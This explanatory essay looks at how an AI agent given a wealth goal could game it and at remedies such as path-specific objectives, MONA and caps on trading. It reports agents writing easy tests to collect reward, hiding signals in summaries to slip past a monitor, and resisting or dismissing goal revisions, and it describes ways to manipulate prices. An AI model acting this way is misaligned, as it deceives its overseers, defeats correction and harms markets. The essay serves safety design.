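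Suppose the official price is $100. If the bundle costs $95 on the market, traders can buy it, deliver it for $100 in new money and make $5. Their purchases push up the bundle's price, and the new money pushes up prices in general. If the bundle costs $105, traders exchange $100 for a bundle and sell it, which takes money out of circulation. The price of the whole bundle therefore stays near $100, while the prices of the goods in it can move freely. The economist Friedrich Hayek supported the idea in 1943, partly because it would limit a government's power to create money at will.

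Critics such as Milton Friedman objected to the cost of keeping so many useful materials in warehouses. The bundle also leaves out services and housing, so the cost of living could rise a lot while the bundle's price stayed at $100. And a government can break its promise to redeem the money, as the United States did with gold in 1971.

A firm could use Graham's bundle as a unit without any government adopting it. If a bundle needs a₁ kilograms of copper, a₂ of wheat and so on, a firm with q₁ of copper and q₂ of wheat has

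complete bundles = the smallest of q₁/a₁, q₂/a₂, …

An agent that learned to make one ingredient cheaply would gain little, because it would still need the others. But a bundle bought at the start would shrink by 26% over ten years if storage and spoilage used up 3% of it each year.

The firm might prefer to count how many bundles its wealth could buy, but then the agent could raise the count by cornering a market, which means buying enough of a good to control its price. Suppose a bundle contains $1 of copper and $1 of wheat, and the agent holds $10 million of copper, which is worth 5 million bundles. If the agent corners the copper market and the price rises tenfold, its copper is worth $100 million on paper. A bundle now costs $11, so the copper is worth about 9.1 million bundles.

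Those gains can disappear quickly. The Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought huge amounts of silver in 1979, and the price rose from about $6 an ounce to nearly $50 in January 1980. After the exchanges restricted new purchases, the price fell below $11 by the end of March. If an agent holding silver had its wealth measured for the last time in January, the whole gain would have counted toward its goal.

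### Hours of labour

Smith's own choice of unit was labour. He argued that a fortune is greater or smaller in proportion to the amount of other people's work that it can buy, a measure economists call labour commanded. With w as the hourly wage,

labour commanded = W / w

At $40 an hour, $10 million buys 250,000 hours of labour. If all wages and prices double and the firm's wealth doubles too, the number of hours stays the same.

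Smith thought labour was the one thing that never changed in value, because the worker always gives up the same amount of "his ease, his liberty, and his happiness" for an hour of work. He admitted that hours are hard to compare, because an hour of hard work may contain more labour than two hours of easy work, and an hour of skilled work may draw on ten years of training.

John Maynard Keynes offered a way to add up different kinds of work in *The Choice of Units*, a chapter of his *General Theory* (1936). He wanted to analyse the economy without using the general price level, which he considered too vague for exact reasoning. An hour of ordinary labour counts as one unit, and an hour of specialised labour that pays twice as much counts as two. The pay for one unit is the wage unit, and a firm's wealth divided by the wage unit is its labour commanded. Keynes acknowledged that the method runs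 into difficulty if the relative pay of different workers changes a lot.

A simple average wage also changes when the mix of workers changes. In April 2020 average hourly pay in the United States jumped by 4.7%, mainly because so many low-paid workers had lost their jobs. A firm that measured its wealth in hours at the average wage would have seen it fall by about 4.5%, although few of the people still working had received a raise. A legal minimum wage is no better, because it can stay fixed while prices rise. The American federal minimum stayed at $7.25 from July 2009 to the end of 2025, so wealth in hours at that wage was dollars divided by a constant, and the inflation loophole was fully open.

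Wages can also lag behind prices. If prices and the value of the firm's land both double while wages rise by only 50%, the land can buy a third more labour than before. The firm can't buy more goods, but its workers have become poorer.

If an agent's goal is measured in hours of labour, halving wages doubles its score. When pay falls from $40 to $20 an hour, the same $10 million buys 500,000 hours instead of 250,000. The agent could try to lower wages by agreeing with other employers to hold pay down or by lobbying against unions. Lower wages would raise its score even if its firm employed nobody, whereas under a real goal they help only if they raise the firm's profits or reduce the prices in the index.

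AI could produce the same result without any conspiracy. O'Keefe and colleagues report that many people expect it to lower wages substantially, though wages would rise if AI mostly made human workers more productive. If wages fell by 90%, the firm's original $10 million would buy ten times as much labour. But the firm might have little use for that labour, since the most likely cause of such a fall is that machines do the work more cheaply.

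### Threshold and maximising goals compared

| Unit | Threshold goal | Maximising goal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wealth | An agent behind its target can catch up by harming others | The agent gains from every loss that others suffer |
| Goods in hand | Cheap production can make the target trivial | The agent converts everything it can into the good |
| Hours of labour | A fall in wages can meet the target on its own | The score grows without limit as wages approach zero |

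Goods in hand are the best of these units for a threshold goal if the firm needs the goods. A manufacturer that wants 500 tonnes of copper can weigh the result, and it benefits if the agent finds a cheaper way to produce copper. A firm that wants general purchasing power should keep the CPI, because copper is a poor substitute for money.

A share, a good and an hour of labour are all unsafe units for a maximising goal. A share of the world's wealth cannot exceed 100%, but that ceiling doesn't rule out gambles on astronomical sums. A firm with $10 million owns about two millionths of one percent of the world's wealth. A one-in-a-million chance of owning everything gives an expected share 50 times as large, so an agent that maximises its expected share would stake the whole firm on it.

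## Removing the agent's reason to move prices

Whether the firm counts dollars, copper or hours of labour, the agent may gain by moving the measure. The firm could instead word the goal so that moving the measure earns the agent nothing. The score is still real wealth:

score = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …) / P

The agent has four causal paths to a higher score. It can earn or make more, push up the price of its holdings, push down P, or push down the price of something it wants and buy more of it for the same money. The firm wants the agent to use only the first. The other three depend on the agent moving a price, so a goal that ignored the agent's own effect on prices would give it no reason to use any of them.

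### Scoring the agent as if it had left prices alone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe how to build such a goal. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what the agent should want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. Their examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, since deliberately moving a price may be illegal. Their method has five steps:

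1. Separate the delicate part of the world, here the prices, from the rest.
2. Choose a default way of acting, such as leaving the money in a bank.
3. Predict how prices would develop if the agent acted that way.
4. Score each possible action using the predicted prices, while letting everything else respond to the action.
5. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

The prediction in step 3 can come from a full simulation of the default, a rule about how prices usually move, or the assumption that prices stay the same.

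In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person will stay put, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, an agent with a path-specific wealth goal would respond to price rises that other people cause but would have no reason to cause one.

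An agent with a path-specific goal might still raise prices by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of goal on a simulated recommendation system, it slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, because users grew keener on whatever they saw. Similarly, an agent that buys wheat for a chain of bakeries raises the price of wheat whether or not it profits from the rise, and a path-specific goal gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

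An agent can also try to change how the firm defines its goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a remedy in which the agent scores every predicted future by its current goal, even if that goal would later change. Persuading the Bureau of Labor Statistics to adopt a more favourable basket would then gain the agent nothing, because it would judge the result by today's basket.

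This remedy can give the agent a reason to prevent revisions to its goal, if it foresees that a revised goal would change its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if it will always follow its present goal, even though it will in fact follow any new one. Such an agent neither seeks nor resists revisions. This result holds only if the written goal affects the world solely through the agent's choices, which would not be true if lenders read the goal before deciding whether to trust the agent.

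They also consider scoring the agent by the goal its owner would have set if the agent had behaved safely throughout. The agent then can't gain by manipulating the firm into setting an easier target, but it may ignore a genuine correction. For example, if the firm tightens the goal after catching the agent cheating, the agent may ignore the change because the firm would not have made it for a well-behaved agent.

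None of this stops an agent from feeding false prices into an unchanged formula, as Argentina's government did. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss scoring the agent on its beliefs about the world, since an agent that forged a price report would still believe the true price. That would require reading the agent's beliefs accurately, which is not yet possible for most of what a large model has learned.

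### Three ways to hold prices still

Suppose every good starts at $1 a unit, and the agent spends the firm's $10 million on 10 million units of farmland. If the agent leaves prices alone for ten years, the index rises to 1.5, the price of farmland rises to $1.50 a unit, and the price of computing power falls to $0.10 a unit. The agent can choose among four plans.

- Work: it runs a good business, puts the profits into land and ends with 20 million units.
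- Pump: it trades land between accounts it secretly controls until the price reaches $15, and has 9 million units left after paying its costs.
- Inflate: it gets the central bank to create so much money that every price ends ten times higher, and keeps its 10 million units.
- Hoard: on the last day it sells its land for $15 million and buys 150 million units of computing power.

Only Work makes the firm richer. The table gives the score of each plan, in millions, under four versions of the goal.

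| Plan | Actual prices | Index frozen at the start | All prices frozen at the start | Prices without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Pump | 90 | 135 | 9 | 9 |
| Inflate | 10 | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| Hoard | 10 | 15 | 150 | 10 |

If wealth is measured at actual prices, the agent pumps. A firm worried about its index might freeze P at its starting value, but that makes the goal nominal again, so the agent inflates. Freezing all prices removes the gain from both pumping and inflating, but it repeats the mistake of valuing things at base-year prices, so the agent hoards whatever has become cheap. The agent chooses Work only if wealth is measured at the prices that would have held without it.

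Nobody can observe those prices. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot reveal effects lasting more than one step, so the firm needs a simulation or further assumptions. The agent can then exploit errors in the resulting model. If the model predicted a price of $0.30 for computing power instead of $0.10, Hoard would score 30 and beat Work. If a model covers a thousand goods with typical errors of 20%, its largest overestimate will usually be nearly twice the good's real price. The agent could almost double its score by buying only that good on the last day.

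The agent can also profit from prices it has lowered. Suppose it sells its land, then spreads a rumour that cuts the price of land by 90%, from $1.50 a unit to $0.15. Its $15 million now buys 100 million units. Without the agent, each unit would still cost $1.50, so the plan scores 100. The full path-specific method prevents this by treating the purchase as if it had taken place at $1.50. But the score then describes a hypothetical balance sheet, which auditors cannot check against the bank's actual one. The method also teaches the agent to ignore that its own large orders drive prices up, so it will overpay.

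Honest work raises a harder problem. If the agent builds a company, the shares would be worth nothing without the agent. Someone has to distinguish between price increases caused by better products and those caused by trading and talk.

A simpler rule that avoids several of these problems is to count each holding at the lower of its actual price and the model's estimate of its price without the agent's trading and talk. Pump then scores 9 and the rumour scores 10. Hoard also scores 10, even if the model overprices computing power. The drawback is that the rule undervalues holdings whose prices the agent hasn't manipulated whenever the model's estimate is too low. If the model's estimates are typically off by 20%, the rule would undervalue an ordinary mixed portfolio by about 7%.

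### Limits on size and ambition

The firm can also reduce the danger by setting a threshold for the agent to reach. If the threshold is stated in real terms, the agent has no reason to pursue astronomical sums, but it may not stop once it reaches the threshold. If the threshold is $100 million, an agent that wants to be certain of passing the final audit has a reason to acquire another $50 million as a margin. The goal should therefore include handing over the money once the auditor confirms the sum.

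A ceiling on the agent's share of each market is meant to keep it a price-taker, with nothing to gain from interfering with prices. If the agent buys a fraction s of a good's supply, the price has to rise until other buyers give up that amount or sellers provide it. Roughly,

price rise = s / (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

where each elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity responds to a 1% change in price. If both are 1, an agent that buys 5% of the supply raises the price by 2.5%. If both are 0.1, as they might be for fuel over a few weeks, the same purchase raises it by 25%. A ceiling that is safe for bread may be much too high for fuel.

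The ceiling on the agent's trading should be a percentage, because $1 million a day is trivial in one market and all the trade in another. But if it is a percentage of total trading, the agent can raise its ceiling by enlarging the total. Suppose other people trade $95 million a day and the agent is limited to 5% of all trading, so it can trade $5 million. If companies it secretly controls trade another $900 million with one another, its limit rises to about $52 million. The total must therefore exclude trades between companies the agent controls. Even then, twenty firms using copies of the same model could each stay within the 5% limit and together make up the whole market.

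Another limit is to have a person approve each step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn this into a training method in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the later rewards it leads to. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate, made before the results are known, of how useful it will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control future states and rewards. An agent trained this way gains nothing by buying tokens in March to inflate a valuation in December, unless the overseer thinks in March that the purchase is a good idea.

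In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the better ones. In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that an applicant's nationality predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and MONA did not. When the researchers based approval on the simulated outcome of a step instead of the overseer's judgement, the model went back to hiding signals in its summaries.

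These tasks had only two steps, far fewer than ten years of running a business would involve. MONA also does not prevent harm that takes a single step, and the agent can still try to mislead the overseer. The method also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot follow, so the MONA paper did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

A firm that rents a finished model can't retrain it, but it can require approval before each plan and judge the agent by its plans rather than its final balance. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest piece of work the overseer can evaluate accurately. A dollar limit, such as "ask before spending more than $100,000", gives the agent a reason to split its purchases. The overseer also has to judge plans in real terms, since approving them for the dollars they will bring reopens the inflation loophole.

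The agent should get approval for making progress, not for being in a promising position. In their work on means and ends, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human judgements. The agent had to use a ladder to fetch a key, but the learned reward gave it credit for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes limiting ambition by training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. The research organisation recommends the utility function

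u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's own wealth in dollars and a higher α means more caution. Utility can never exceed 1, however large w becomes. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The purpose is to let people pay a badly motivated AI to cooperate instead of rebelling.

The firm could apply the same formula to its own wealth, with a much smaller α. At α = 0.00000001, a one-in-a-million chance of any sum, however large, is worth no more than a guaranteed $100.

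But α is a number per dollar, so its meaning changes when the dollar's value does. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI with α = 0.01 can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, and it cooperates. If all prices and sums rise tenfold while α stays the same, the choice becomes a 51% chance of $3,940 or a 99% chance of $100. The AI then steals, because stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating has 0.51. A redenomination that removes six zeros has the opposite effect, making every sum so small that the AI becomes almost indifferent to risk.

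Wealth in the formula should therefore be real wealth, W / P, which again gives the agent a reason to lower the price index P. Risk aversion discourages gambles, but an agent that is sure it can game the index without being caught will still do so. Forethought concedes a similar limit for its own proposal, which deters an AI only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully.

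### Theory about incomplete objectives

All these limits exist because a written goal leaves out things its author cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared AI designers with people who draft contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into terms they can implement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) then modeled the problem mathematically. In this model, the owner values several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the agent's objective mentions only some of these features.

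They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every feature its objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could sacrifice a little more of that feature to gain something its objective includes. They also prove that the owner can end up arbitrarily badly off. This second result requires that pushing any feature far enough becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

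Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that is easy to adapt to a firm. Let x be the firm's wealth and y its reputation, both at least zero, and suppose the firm values x + y. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best the firm can do is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises only wealth ends up at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for a firm that started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for a firm that started with 2 of each.

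So the theorems do not show that a goal of wealth alone always harms its owner. As Neth points out, the outcome depends on how low the neglected features can go. He also objects that the condition for unlimited harm excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, even though a narrow objective can do damage in those cases too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could hold constant everything its objective doesn't mention, which is hard when nobody has a full list of those things. Alternatively, the owner could regularly revise the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. They prove that revision helps if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the owner revises the objective. A quarterly review is of little use if the agent can ruin the firm's reputation in a week.

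More recent theory is gloomier about goals that nobody revises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed objective must contain to be safe if it judges a very capable agent only by outcomes. Their lower bound has the form

information needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the best chance such an agent has, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify a safe outcome and alternatives in case it proves unattainable. If a is one in a billion, that takes about a billion alternatives. Under the same assumptions, an agent that acts at random is harmless, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. An agent with suitably limited abilities can also provably do better than one that knows nothing about its task.

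The bound depends on the strong assumption that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human values are more regular than that, since someone who objects to one fraud will object to the next. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argues that the total remains enormous, but it still treats the groups as unrelated. The bound also counts whatever the agent learned about people's wishes in training, so a short instruction isn't unsafe merely because it is short. The result is a good reason not to leave a maximising goal unchanged for ten years while the models pursuing it improve.

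The firm could add these limits to its instruction:

> The auditor will count each holding at its market price or at the price it would have had without the agent's trading, lobbying and public statements, whichever is lower. The agent may not account for more than 2% of any month's trade in any good, asset or loan. Everything the agent controls counts as one trader, and trades among the things it controls do not count toward the month's total. A person whose pay does not depend on the results must approve each plan before the agent carries it out. Every dollar amount in this instruction is in dollars of the starting date, adjusted by P. Once the auditor confirms that the agent has reached a stated target, the agent hands over control of the money. The firm will review the goal every three months and may change it without the agent's consent.

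### Whether a capable agent would know what the firm meant

The instruction now runs to several hundred words, although a model that can run a business would know without them that a firm asking for $100 million does not want hyperinflation. Current models do fill in most of what people leave unsaid. But an agent can know what somebody meant without wanting to do it, just as a lawyer can see exactly what a contract was supposed to achieve and still advise a client to use the loophole.

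Current models sometimes behave like that lawyer, as the cheating in CheatBench showed. MONA uses the same gap between knowledge and motive for a good purpose. A MONA-trained agent may know how to set up a trick that would earn it reward later and still not do it, because its training gave it no reason to care about that reward.

An agent's motives come largely from its training, which is imprecise. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no real training process produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, however well the designers wrote it. Data are finite, models have limited capacity, and the search for the best model stops early. An image model that has mostly seen insects on leaves may learn to associate leaves with insects. Similarly, a model trained to do what people mean may learn to do what looks right to the people who check its work. These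 errors could also make a model less ruthless than a bad goal implies, but the firm can't know that in advance.

A designer could make the firm's intention the agent's goal and have the agent treat what the firm says as evidence of that intention. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Such an agent has a reason to ask questions, since it wants to learn what the firm wants. But the designer has to specify how people's words relate to their wishes. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative and keep doing what it believes the firm wants, even while the firm is telling it to stop.

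The firm should still state its intention plainly at the top of the instruction. This takes almost no effort and may reduce cheating, but it can't replace the ceiling on trading, the approval of plans or the audit, because the firm can enforce those even when an agent understands the intention perfectly but pursues a different goal.
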